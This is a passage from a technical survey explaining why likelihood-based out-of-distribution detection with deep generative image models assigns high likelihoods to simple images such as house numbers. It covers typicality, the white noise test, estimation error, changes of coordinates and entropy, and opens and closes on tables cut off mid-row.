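| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
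| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Bomatter and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and snow. The new method had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the two-sided likelihood test and 0.78 for density of states estimation. It did much better than the likelihood test on JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.44) but worse on altered contrast (0.60 against 0.69).

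These results help explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though many of them have ordinary likelihoods. The latent vectors of some house numbers contain checkerboard patterns. These patterns almost never appear in the random noise from which a flow generates images, so the flow will almost never produce those house numbers. Those images lie outside a region that contains nearly all of the model's samples but is not defined by likelihood. This is a stronger kind of typicality than the one in the original hypothesis, and it does not explain why house numbers get high likelihoods.

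Errors in the model also show up in the latent vector. Images with large, plain backgrounds produce flat patches there, whether they are CIFAR-10 photographs or house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the patches come from the flow's neural network, a common image-processing design called a U-Net. The flow would almost never generate these CIFAR-10 photographs, although they come from the same source as its training data.

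## A white noise test and a plain Gaussian that fails in the same way

The strongest defense of the typicality explanation so far came in 2020 from Wang and colleagues, who had already treated single images as long sequences of numbers. They agreed with Nalisnick and colleagues that the most likely images need not be typical, but they doubted that anyone could check directly whether a photograph is in the typical set. No theorem guarantees that the log-likelihoods of photographs fall in a narrow band, and checking an image's distance from the Gaussian shell requires a very accurate model, which they suspected is much harder to achieve than convincing samples. So they used an easier test, which checks whether a model's errors are uncorrelated when it predicts an image value by value.

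### Prediction residuals

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ predicts each color value from the values before it. The residual is the actual value minus the mean of the prediction. If the model expects 120 on average and the value is 128, the residual is 8. Wang and colleagues divide each residual by σ_t, its standard deviation for in-distribution images:

R_t = (x_t − E[x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}]) / σ_t

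If the predicted means are correct, each residual averages zero whatever came before it. If positive residuals tended to follow positive ones, the model would have missed something predictable. Residuals at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and if their variance is also constant, they form a white noise sequence.

White noise need not be independent. A photograph's residuals can be large throughout a patch of grass and small throughout the sky and still be white noise, as long as earlier residuals don't help to predict whether the next one is positive or negative. An imperfect model can meet this weaker condition more easily than full independence. The test also needs only accurate means, whereas a likelihood test needs the whole predicted distribution to be accurate. Analysts of financial data have long checked their models this way. *Parametric and nonparametric models and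 methods in financial econometrics*, a 2008 survey, states that a good model's residuals behave like white noise.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked why the residuals of novel images should be different. Wang and colleagues expect them to contain structure that the model never learned to predict. For example, if a model of photographs underestimates the brightness of one point on a digit, it will probably underestimate the next point too. This assumption about images is unproven, but they supported it with measurements.

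### The Box–Pierce statistic

To measure the correlations, Wang and colleagues use the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series. For a sequence T₁, …, T_d of standardized residuals, it is

Q = d (ρ̂₁² + ρ̂₂² + … + ρ̂_L²), where ρ̂_l = (1/(d − l)) Σ T_t T_{t+l}

Here ρ̂_l estimates the correlation between residuals l positions apart, and L is the largest distance, or lag, used in the test. A large Q marks an image as OOD.

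If the residuals are independent, each ρ̂_l is random with a magnitude of about 1/√d, so each lag adds about 1 to Q and the total is about L. A real correlation adds much more. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, a correlation of 0.1 at one lag adds about 31. This contribution is proportional to d, so the test detects a given correlation more easily in high dimensions.

The residuals form a single sequence, row by row, with three color values per pixel, so in an image 32 pixels wide, the same color value one row down comes 96 positions later. At most other lags, the residuals have no fixed spatial relationship, and the estimated correlations are mostly noise for both familiar and novel images. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only lags that are multiples of 96, which compare each value with those directly below it.

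Using only the vertical lags can make an increase in Q much easier to detect. If the test used every lag up to 960, Q would have a standard deviation of about 44 for independent residuals, and an increase of 31 would be hard to detect. With only the ten vertical lags in that range, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the same increase stands out clearly.

### An outlier of exactly typical length

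Wang and colleagues construct an outlier to show how their test differs from one based on length. They pick a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeat its two coordinates until the sequence has d entries. The squares of each pair add up to 2, so for d = 3,072 the squared length is exactly 3,072. The sequence therefore lies on the Gaussian shell, and a test based on length doesn't detect it.

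But every entry equals the one two places earlier, so the estimated correlation at lag 2 is about 1, which alone adds about 3,072 to Q. The version for images also detects the repetition, because 96 is even and so entries 96 places apart are equal.

The white noise test also misses some atypical sequences. A sequence of zeros lies at the center of the Gaussian, where density is highest but samples are atypical. It gives Q = 0 under the formula above, so the test would rank it as less suspicious than any photograph. A random sequence of +1s and −1s would pass both the white noise test and the typicality test because it has exactly the right length and no correlations, although a Gaussian would never produce it. The white noise test checks a different property from the typicality test, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a generalization.

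### Results on standard datasets

Wang and colleagues tested six pairs of datasets. They used PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and PixelSNAIL, another autoregressive model, for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. One baseline was a likelihood-ratio test by Joan Serrà and colleagues, which compares the model's likelihood with the likelihood implied by an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

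| Trained on | OOD images | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Likelihood ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

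The white noise test does far better than the one-sided test on SVHN. However, the two-sided test detects SVHN images much more reliably than the white noise test under the TinyImageNet model, and the likelihood ratio beats the white noise test on both CelebA pairs and, slightly, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Wang and colleagues also applied the white noise test to a multivariate Gaussian and two VAEs of different sizes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CelebA as the OOD set, the test scored only 0.61 to 0.67 with these models, no better than the one-sided likelihood test. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it scored 0.67 with the smaller VAE, compared with 0.81 for the two-sided test. But across all four models and six pairs, the white noise test never scored below 0.61, whereas each of the likelihood-based tests fell below 0.5 at least once.

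### A Gaussian that prefers house numbers

The multivariate Gaussian also serves as a control. Fitting it to CIFAR-10 takes only the average image and the covariance of every pair of color values, about 4.7 million numbers. It has no layers and needs no gradient descent. If the reversal were a fault specific to deep networks, the Gaussian should not show it.

| Trained on | OOD images | Autoregressive model, one-sided | Gaussian, one-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
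|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The Gaussian assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs even more consistently than PixelCNN++ does. It also ranks the datasets in the wrong order on exactly the same four pairs as the autoregressive models.

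The Gaussian's residuals explain how one model can fail so badly with one test and do so well with another. A Gaussian predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier ones, plus a constant. If W_t is the standardized residual, then

log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ W_t²

The likelihood test depends only on the size of the residuals, while the white noise test measures their correlations. Images of house numbers have high likelihoods because their residuals are small, but those residuals are correlated.

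The size of the gap also has an exact formula. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10, and let S be the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over SVHN images. Then

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] = ½ (d − Tr[Σ⁻¹S])

The trace adds up the ratios of SVHN's spread to CIFAR-10's along each of CIFAR-10's d principal directions, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation. SVHN gets the higher average likelihood if these ratios average less than one. Every direction counts equally, however little CIFAR-10 varies along it. Smooth, large-scale patterns account for most of the variance in photographs but few of the directions, so the sum depends mostly on the many directions of fine detail, which house numbers have less of.

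This adds the correlations between pixels, which matter a great deal, to the 2018 variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which implies a noise standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. The variance was still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but SVHN's likelihoods fell below CIFAR-10's.

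Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the reversal. Their experiment rules out an explanation based on the variance of individual pixels, but its result is consistent with the full-covariance formula. The noise adds the same variance in every direction. This added variance is less than 0.1% of a typical pixel's variance, but about 40% of the variance in a direction where CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. With enough such directions, faint noise can change the sign of the gap.

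### How much the control supports

The Gaussian control shows that a model can assign higher likelihood to house numbers without any neural network, which counts against explanations that depend on particular architectures. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes two such explanations. One attributes the problem to convolutional networks, and the other to the coupling layers of flows, which transform part of a vector using the rest. The paper rejects both as the root cause because the problem is not specific to one network structure.

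An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, also fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Held-out photographs had an average log-likelihood of about 5,060 and house numbers about −199,300. Likelihood separated the two perfectly, with house numbers lower, as Bishop's rule requires. Masked autoregressive flows, which use neither convolutions nor coupling layers, also separated them perfectly. Just and Ghosal concluded that the reversal was largely confined to models with those components.

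The two teams' results may differ because they prepared the pixels differently, since the Gaussian's likelihood depends heavily on directions in which the training images hardly vary. Wang and colleagues' control therefore shows that a Gaussian can reproduce the reversal, but not that every Gaussian fitted to these photographs will.

The Gaussian does not reproduce the other well-known reversal either. When Just and Ghosal fitted one to FashionMNIST, handwritten digits got lower likelihoods than clothes, with an AUROC of 0.865. More flexible flows fitted the clothes better but were worse at detecting digits:

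| Model trained on FashionMNIST | Average log-likelihood of held-out clothes | AUROC for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 0.865 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, small | 613 | 0.918 |
| Masked autoregressive flow, large | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.500 |

If estimation error caused the high likelihoods of digits, we would expect a better fit to help. Among the three flows, a better fit made the problem worse, which is mild evidence for the geometric explanation. But a better average score on clothes doesn't guarantee a more accurate density for digits, and Just and Ghosal themselves blame the optimization.

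A more basic limitation is that a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, because it captures only their mean and covariances. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) points out that most of the structure in a natural image survives when one removes its correlations and equalizes its power across frequencies. A Gaussian cannot represent the edges and shapes that remain. It assigns higher likelihood to house numbers, but the true distribution of photographs might not. A critic who blames estimation error for the failure could therefore cite the same experiment, because the Gaussian is a poor estimate of that distribution.

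The reversal doesn't require a neural network, but deep networks may have biases that contribute to it and that a Gaussian lacks. Lu and colleagues trained a Glow on a single, complex CIFAR-10 photograph and used it to rank the test images by density. At two stages of training, its rankings had correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 with those of a Glow trained on the whole dataset. Even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48. One photograph gives almost no information about how common simple images are, so much of Glow's tendency to assign them high density must come from the network.

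### An experiment with a known distribution

The true density of photographs is unknown, so Wang and colleagues used a VAE in place of the true distribution. They trained other models on images generated by the VAE and compared these models' densities with the VAE's.

They made outliers by setting half of the latent code to zero before decoding it. This resembles the Gaussian example because it moves the code from the shell towards the center. For a code with 64 components, zeroing 32 of them halves the expected squared length and raises the latent log-density by 16 nats on average. The probability that 32 given components all fall within 0.1 of zero is about 10⁻³⁵, so the VAE would almost never draw such a code by chance, and the training set would contain no such examples.

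One model was a PixelCNN++ and the other was an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a single number, its energy. Lower energy means higher density. Computing the density requires a normalizing constant that is usually intractable, but ranking images by density does not. Energy-based models had attracted attention because they seemed to avoid the reversal. In *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), an energy-based model had an average AUROC of 0.62 on several kinds of OOD images, compared with 0.47 for PixelCNN++.

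Wang and colleagues found that both kinds of model can misestimate the density of outliers. A low likelihood for OOD images therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the true density. If an outlier's true density is high, a model that assigns it a low likelihood is useful for detecting it but estimates its density poorly.

Later energy-based models detect house numbers very well. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) reports AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on SVHN for three recent models trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.56 to 0.72 on CIFAR-100. Energy-based models can also still be biased toward simple images. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), found that those trained without class labels gave higher likelihoods to smoothed versions of a dataset.

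The VAE experiment supports reading high likelihoods cautiously, but it also supports the other side, because it confirms that the model's density can be wrong where there are no training images. The density there depends largely on how the network generalizes.

### Calibration and the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures of likelihood tests "should not be taken as unequivocal evidence of model miscalibration". The conclusion is sound, because even a perfect model of a high-dimensional Gaussian assigns its highest density to the center, which lies outside the typical set.

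They also argue that the success of the white noise test suggests the models are, in some sense, calibrated on these outliers. The Gaussian control undermines that argument, because the test worked better with the Gaussian than with the autoregressive models on five of the six dataset pairs, even though the Gaussian is a much cruder model of photographs. A successful test shows that a model's residuals contain useful information, but its densities can still be wrong.

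Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the success of such a simple model also casts doubt on the benchmarks. If linear predictions can separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a detector can do well on this pair by using low-level differences in texture, without recognizing anything in the images. They therefore built the reduced CIFAR-100 benchmark, where likelihood tests did little better than guessing.

The way researchers resize images can change the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector by Alvin Heng and colleagues that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to match the faces. Enlarging an image blurs it, which could have helped the detector separate the two datasets. When Heng and colleagues shrank the faces instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

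## The argument that estimation error, not geometry, is at fault

Wang and colleagues had warned against blaming the models whenever a likelihood test fails. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues argued that the models are to blame after all. In their view, house numbers have high likelihoods only under the trained network, not under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. The argument has four steps:

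1. The source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would never yield a house number, however many images one drew from it.
2. The two distributions therefore have disjoint supports (a distribution's support is the region where it places any probability at all), so the true density of photographs is zero at every house number.
3. Trained models give house numbers higher densities than photographs.
4. The models are therefore wrong about house numbers, and the reversal is a case of estimation error.

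If this is right, Bishop's rule does not need to change. A perfect model would assign zero density to every image of a house number, so a one-sided test would detect them all.

The argument depends on its first step, which Zhang and colleagues admit is "untestable". Nobody expects to find a house number among the photographs, but we would expect the same whether its probability was zero or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. House numbers would also never turn up under the geometric explanation, because they would have a negligible share of the probability mass.

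Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the supports are disjoint. They point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the photographs would make the density positive everywhere. But this does little to support the geometric explanation, which requires a high density at house numbers. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and every photograph differs from a given house number by at least ten levels in a typical color value, the log-density at the house number is more than 100,000 nats below that of a typical noisy photograph. The uniform noise that researchers add when they train flows doesn't even make the supports overlap, because it never moves one stored image into another's range.

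The argument also works if the true density at house numbers is merely lower than at photographs, rather than exactly zero, because a model that assigns house numbers the higher density is still wrong.

### How small an error would be enough

A model that makes such a large mistake might be expected to fit photographs badly. Zhang and colleagues show that it need not. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over 10⁶ images, and 10⁴ novel images have a true probability of zero. A model takes 1% of the probability of each true image and shares it equally among the novel ones. Each true image now has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and each novel image has 0.01/10⁴ = 10⁻⁶. Every novel image is therefore more probable than any true one, yet the loss on held-out images (their average negative log-likelihood) has hardly changed. With fewer novel images, the change is smaller still:

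| Number of novel images | Probability mass moved | Held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | none | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

Moving a share ε of the probability mass lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − ε) nats per image, which is about ε when ε is small. This reduction does not grow with image size. For a 32 by 32 color image, moving 1% of the mass adds about 0.000005 bits per dimension, far less than the differences researchers report between models.

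The model in the first example would generate a novel image about once in a hundred samples. A model that never generates house numbers must give them far less probability mass than that, so they must occupy a far smaller region. Both the geometric explanation and the estimation-error explanation require house numbers to have high density in a tiny volume. They differ on whether the true distribution also has that high density or only the model does.

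Nalisnick and colleagues could reply that their 2019 paper was about the model's typical set, not that of the data. Suppose the model above moves 0.01% of its mass onto a single novel image. That image has a negative log-likelihood of 9.2 nats, compared with 13.8 for the true images, and appears once in 10,000 samples. It lies well outside the model's typical set, and its high likelihood is entirely an error. The claim that out-of-distribution images lie outside a model's typical set can therefore be true even if Zhang and colleagues are right that estimation error is at fault. They note, however, that the 2019 paper did not mention estimation error.

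The calculation shows that a good model could make this mistake, but not that Glow or PixelCNN did. It also assumes that the misplaced probability mass falls on the novel images. A complete explanation has to include a reason why training would put that mass on images of house numbers.

### Overlapping supports

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set hypothesis has an implausible consequence, which is that no test could perfectly separate photographs from house numbers. If the true density of photographs is high at images of house numbers, the supports of the two distributions must overlap. Their Proposition 2 states that every test then has a non-zero probability of error, even with perfect knowledge of the photographs' distribution.

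For stored images, the proposition is correct. Pixel values are whole numbers, so overlapping supports mean that at least one image has a positive probability under both distributions, and any fixed classification of that image will sometimes be wrong. But the probability of error can be negligible. For example, two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, both centered at zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5 in every direction, have positive density everywhere, so their supports overlap completely. Samples have squared lengths of about 3,072 under the first, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 1,536 under the second, with a standard deviation of 39. If a test separates them at a squared length of 2,129, each kind of error has a probability below 10⁻³⁹.

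This pair also behaves as photographs and house numbers do under the typical set hypothesis. Under the wider Gaussian, samples from the narrower one have log-densities about 768 nats higher than samples from the wider one. A two-sided test gets almost every pair of samples right, whereas a one-sided test gets almost all of them wrong. Nearly perfect detection is therefore possible even when the supports overlap.

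For continuous distributions, the proposition is false as stated. One counterexample is a Gaussian that covers the whole plane, paired with a distribution confined to a diagonal line. The line lies inside the Gaussian's support, but the Gaussian has zero probability of producing a point exactly on it. A test that flags points on the line and accepts all others therefore has zero probability of error.

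Disjoint supports would not make detection easy either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no algorithm that sees samples from only one of two distributions can learn to separate them for every pair with disjoint supports. Any finite sample fits infinitely many such pairs. Learning becomes possible under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between the supports or a smooth enough density for one of the distributions. If the supports were disjoint, a perfect model of photographs would solve the problem, but training would not be guaranteed to find one.

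### When a wrong model detects better

Suppose the training images have true density p and the novel images have an overlapping density q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for telling them apart is the ratio p(x)/q(x). A model whose density is proportional to this ratio is wrong about the training images, but it usually detects the novel ones better than p does.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, treating its distribution as the true one. They trained a smaller Glow for only 50 epochs on 40,000 images sampled from the original. On new samples from the original, the original averaged 3.45 bits per dimension and the smaller model 3.67. Yet the smaller model was better at detecting CelebA faces as OOD, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the original. It gave lower likelihoods to both sets of images, but the drop was larger for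 the faces.

This is a weak objection to the typical set hypothesis. The result follows because a density describes one distribution, whereas detection compares two. It would be strange only if we assumed that the true density is the best detector, and people who propose a two-sided test have already dropped that assumption. The experiment is also a single comparison with a difference of 0.02. The faces had lower likelihoods than the training images, so the experiment does not involve the reversal.

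Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same fact to argue against likelihood tests in general. A detector should estimate the probability that an image is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds are proportional to q(x)/p(x), and p alone gives no information about q. In their example, normal and novel data follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2 respectively. The model is a Gaussian whose mean μ can vary. The true value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because the test wrongly flags large negative values. Moving μ towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible, while the model's fit to the normal data becomes arbitrarily bad.

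Li and colleagues found similar conflicts with real data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a classifier's internal features for ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one. The fit got worse at every step, but detection of unfamiliar classes improved. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, improvements in likelihood eventually made CIFAR-10 harder to detect.

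These results make it less likely that better likelihoods alone will solve the problem, but they don't refute the estimation-error account. As the calculation with 10⁶ images shows, we can infer very little about a model's density elsewhere from its average score on faces. If the supports are disjoint, p is zero at every novel image, so a perfect estimate of p would be enough to detect it without any knowledge of q.

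### Why the typical set and not another set

Researchers usually trust the typical set because it is small and contains nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues reply that other sets also meet both conditions. In a long series of tosses of the biased coin, all heads lies outside the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence, such as the one with all its heads first and all its tails last, with all heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. A test based on this new set would accept all heads and flag the removed sequence.

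Nalisnick and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability, although its size is of the same order. For 1,600 tosses the typical set has about 2¹²⁹⁸ members, so replacing one of them will almost certainly never affect a real sequence from the coin. But the swap does change how all heads is classified, and the dispute is about outcomes of that kind.

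If the goal were a small set, the best choice would be to collect outcomes from most to least probable, starting with all heads, which is Bishop's one-sided rule. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) state that this rule is optimal if novel data are spread uniformly over the support of the training distribution. The density of the novel data, q, is then constant, so ranking by q(x)/p(x) is the same as ranking by low density p(x). The two-sided test does better when novel images are concentrated in regions of unusually high density. The choice between the two therefore depends on what one expects novel images to be like, which the definition of the typical set does not specify.

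Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on which quantity one measures. The center of a high-dimensional Gaussian is highly atypical by length but typical by the average of its components, which is zero, as expected. A vector of 3,072 ones has exactly the length of the Gaussian shell, but the average of its components is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. The entropy-based definition of typicality uses length for the Gaussian because density depends on length, so its justification depends on the density.

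### What a change of coordinates does

Density depends on how the data are represented. Stretching a region of the data space lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding the images without losing information should not change which ones are judged novel. Density can't meet this standard, though a classifier can, because a re-encoded photograph of a frog still shows a frog.

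Their simplest example replaces each value in a data vector with its percentile, given the values before it. The result is uniform over a cube, whatever the original distribution. All points then have a density of 1, so a one-sided test cannot rank them. The entropy and every point's information content are both zero, so every point is in the typical set and the typicality test accepts everything.

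Other encodings can produce almost any ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove that if s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at each point equals s(x). Stretching or squeezing a single coordinate is enough. Rankings can change even if the data must follow a standard Gaussian in the new coordinates, because a suitable map can exchange the center with a point in the Gaussian shell while leaving the distribution unchanged. Whether the test uses density or typicality, the two points then swap their status as outlier and inlier.

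The effect on the typical set is easy to write down. If J(x) is the logarithm of the factor by which the new coordinates stretch space around x, then

new gap = old gap + (J(x) − E[J])

where the gap is −log p(x) minus the entropy, and E[J] is the average over the distribution. Multiplying every pixel value by a constant makes J the same everywhere, so the typical set stays the same. Most other changes alter it. For example, take brightness values between 0 and 1 and square them. An image with every value at 0.1 gains 3 bits per dimension over an image with every value at 0.8. SVHN's whole lead over held-out photographs was 1.075.

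Stored images are a partial exception. Renumbering the 256 brightness levels does not change any image's probability, and so does not affect the typical set of a model such as PixelCNN. But someone had to choose which shades of light share a level, and Le Lan and Dinh note that this kind of choice does change probabilities.

Kim and Yoon still cite this work in 2026 as showing that the reversal can occur under a perfect model. It shows that the reversal occurs in some coordinates, but not that it occurs in ordinary pixel values for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues also reply that no change of coordinates can move a point into the support, so if the true density of a house number is zero, it stays zero under any encoding of the image. The coordinate argument is therefore strongest against the normative claim, since it removes any special reason to define novelty by the typical set of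 pixel values.

### What flows learn from images

If estimation error is at fault, we still need to explain why the errors favor house numbers. The training objective does not explain this, because it depends only on the density at the training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that for any model with bounded density and any finite set of other images, there is a distribution with the same density as the model at every training image and arbitrarily high density at the other images. The design of the network must therefore help determine which unfamiliar images get high densities.

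Kirichenko and colleagues traced this in flows such as RealNVP and Glow. Each layer uses one part of the image, a, to transform the rest, b:

new b = (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

The volume term in the log-likelihood is the sum of the scales s. Large scales raise it, but they also lengthen the latent vector, which lowers the Gaussian term. The layer can avoid this if the shift t first brings b close to zero, so it learns to predict b from a and subtract the prediction. Usually a and b alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the layer can predict each pixel in b from its neighbors, which tend to have similar colors in almost any picture. A flow trained only on images of clothes predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well.

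Hiding neighboring pixels did not stop later layers from predicting accurately. When each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other, the first layer predicted badly, but the second and third reconstructed digits almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer used it. Passing information this way became harder when it had to go through more layers before returning to the same part of the image, or when the prediction network had a narrow bottleneck. With either change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave digits lower likelihoods than clothes on average. With a flow trained on CelebA, the bottleneck helped, but house numbers still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

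Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, changed the architecture more drastically. They replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighborhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The new model fitted FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

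They also compared ordinary Glows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. The models ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Even a model trained only on house numbers ranks images almost exactly as one trained on animals and vehicles does. Both rank house numbers highest, which explains why detection looks so good when the model is trained on house numbers and so bad when house numbers are the out-of-distribution images.

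Another experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues shows that what an image depicts has very little influence on the likelihood Glow assigns to it. They split images into waves of different frequencies and combined the strengths of one image's waves with the positions of another's. People looking at the mixture recognize the image that supplied the positions, but the mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the other.

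The training images have surprisingly little influence on how models rank images by likelihood. Lu and colleagues found that a Glow trained on one complex photograph still favors simple images. They also retrained models on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihoods, and Glow's new ranking of the test images had a correlation of 1.00 with the original. The effect also appears in iGPT, which is an autoregressive model rather than a flow. Its rankings at two stages of training on a single photograph had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with the original.

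Together these experiments supply much of what the calculation lacked, by showing that a network's design pushes it towards high densities for smooth images, whatever it has learned about their content. A high likelihood for a house number is therefore poor evidence that the true density is high, but it isn't evidence that the true density is low either. Real photographs also contain smooth patches, and a perfect model would have to assign high densities to them. The fully connected Glow illustrates the difficulty, since it ranks clothes and digits in the order that Zhang and colleagues consider correct but is by far the worse model of clothes.

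### Features in place of pixels

Likelihoods separate OOD images from in-distribution ones much better when the model learns from features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues represented each image by 1,792 features from a classifier trained on ImageNet and trained a RealNVP on those. With CelebA or SVHN as the training data, the AUROCs were close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.06 for a RealNVP trained on pixels. As they point out, 1,792 features is not many fewer than 3,072 pixel values, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the reversal. However, the features may vary in far fewer than 1,792 independent directions.

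Järve and colleagues did something similar with a diffusion model and features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Their one-sided test on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.87, whereas Schirrmeister and colleagues measured 0.52 for a Glow trained on pixels. Both results fit the view that pixel models respond to the wrong properties of an image. They also fit the coordinate argument, because the features describe the images differently and discard much of the fine detail.

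### Training the likelihoods down

If estimation error leads the models to assign too high a likelihood to images of house numbers (SVHN), it should be possible to correct them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another. The flows very clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, so they have the capacity to tell these images apart.

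Zhang and colleagues repeated this with PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and MNIST, training five models in each way:

| Training | Average log-likelihood of held-out clothes | AUROC for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | −1,550 | 0.097 |
| Also lowering the likelihood of digits | −1,562 | 1.000 |

Detection went from almost always wrong to perfect, while log-likelihood fell by 12 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same architecture has solutions that are about as good and don't show the reversal, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

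The correction does not carry over reliably to other images. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, SVHN still had likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10. They cite an earlier PixelCNN experiment by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that did better by lowering the likelihoods of images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. After that training, CIFAR-10 had higher likelihoods than any of the other benchmark datasets.

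The small decline in the model's score for clothes also does not show which ranking is correct. Digits make up a negligible share of the probability mass on either account, so a model can raise or lower their density enormously with almost no effect on that score. If the true density of digits were high, training the model to lower it would introduce an error that would barely change the score on held-out clothes.

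## Simple images, low entropy and small volumes

Novel images that get high likelihoods are usually simpler than the training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain this pattern in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* by splitting a dataset's average likelihood into two parts.

For images from a distribution q, the average negative log-likelihood is their entropy plus their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model, which is zero if the model's distribution is the same as q and positive otherwise:

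E_q[−log p_θ(x)] = H[q] + KL[q, p_θ]

In terms of compression, the entropy is the shortest possible average code length for images from q, and the KL divergence is the extra average length from using a code designed for the model's distribution. Images can therefore get high likelihoods because the model fits them well or because they are simple enough to have short codes under almost any model.

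The following figures are invented, in bits per dimension:

| Images | Entropy | KL divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
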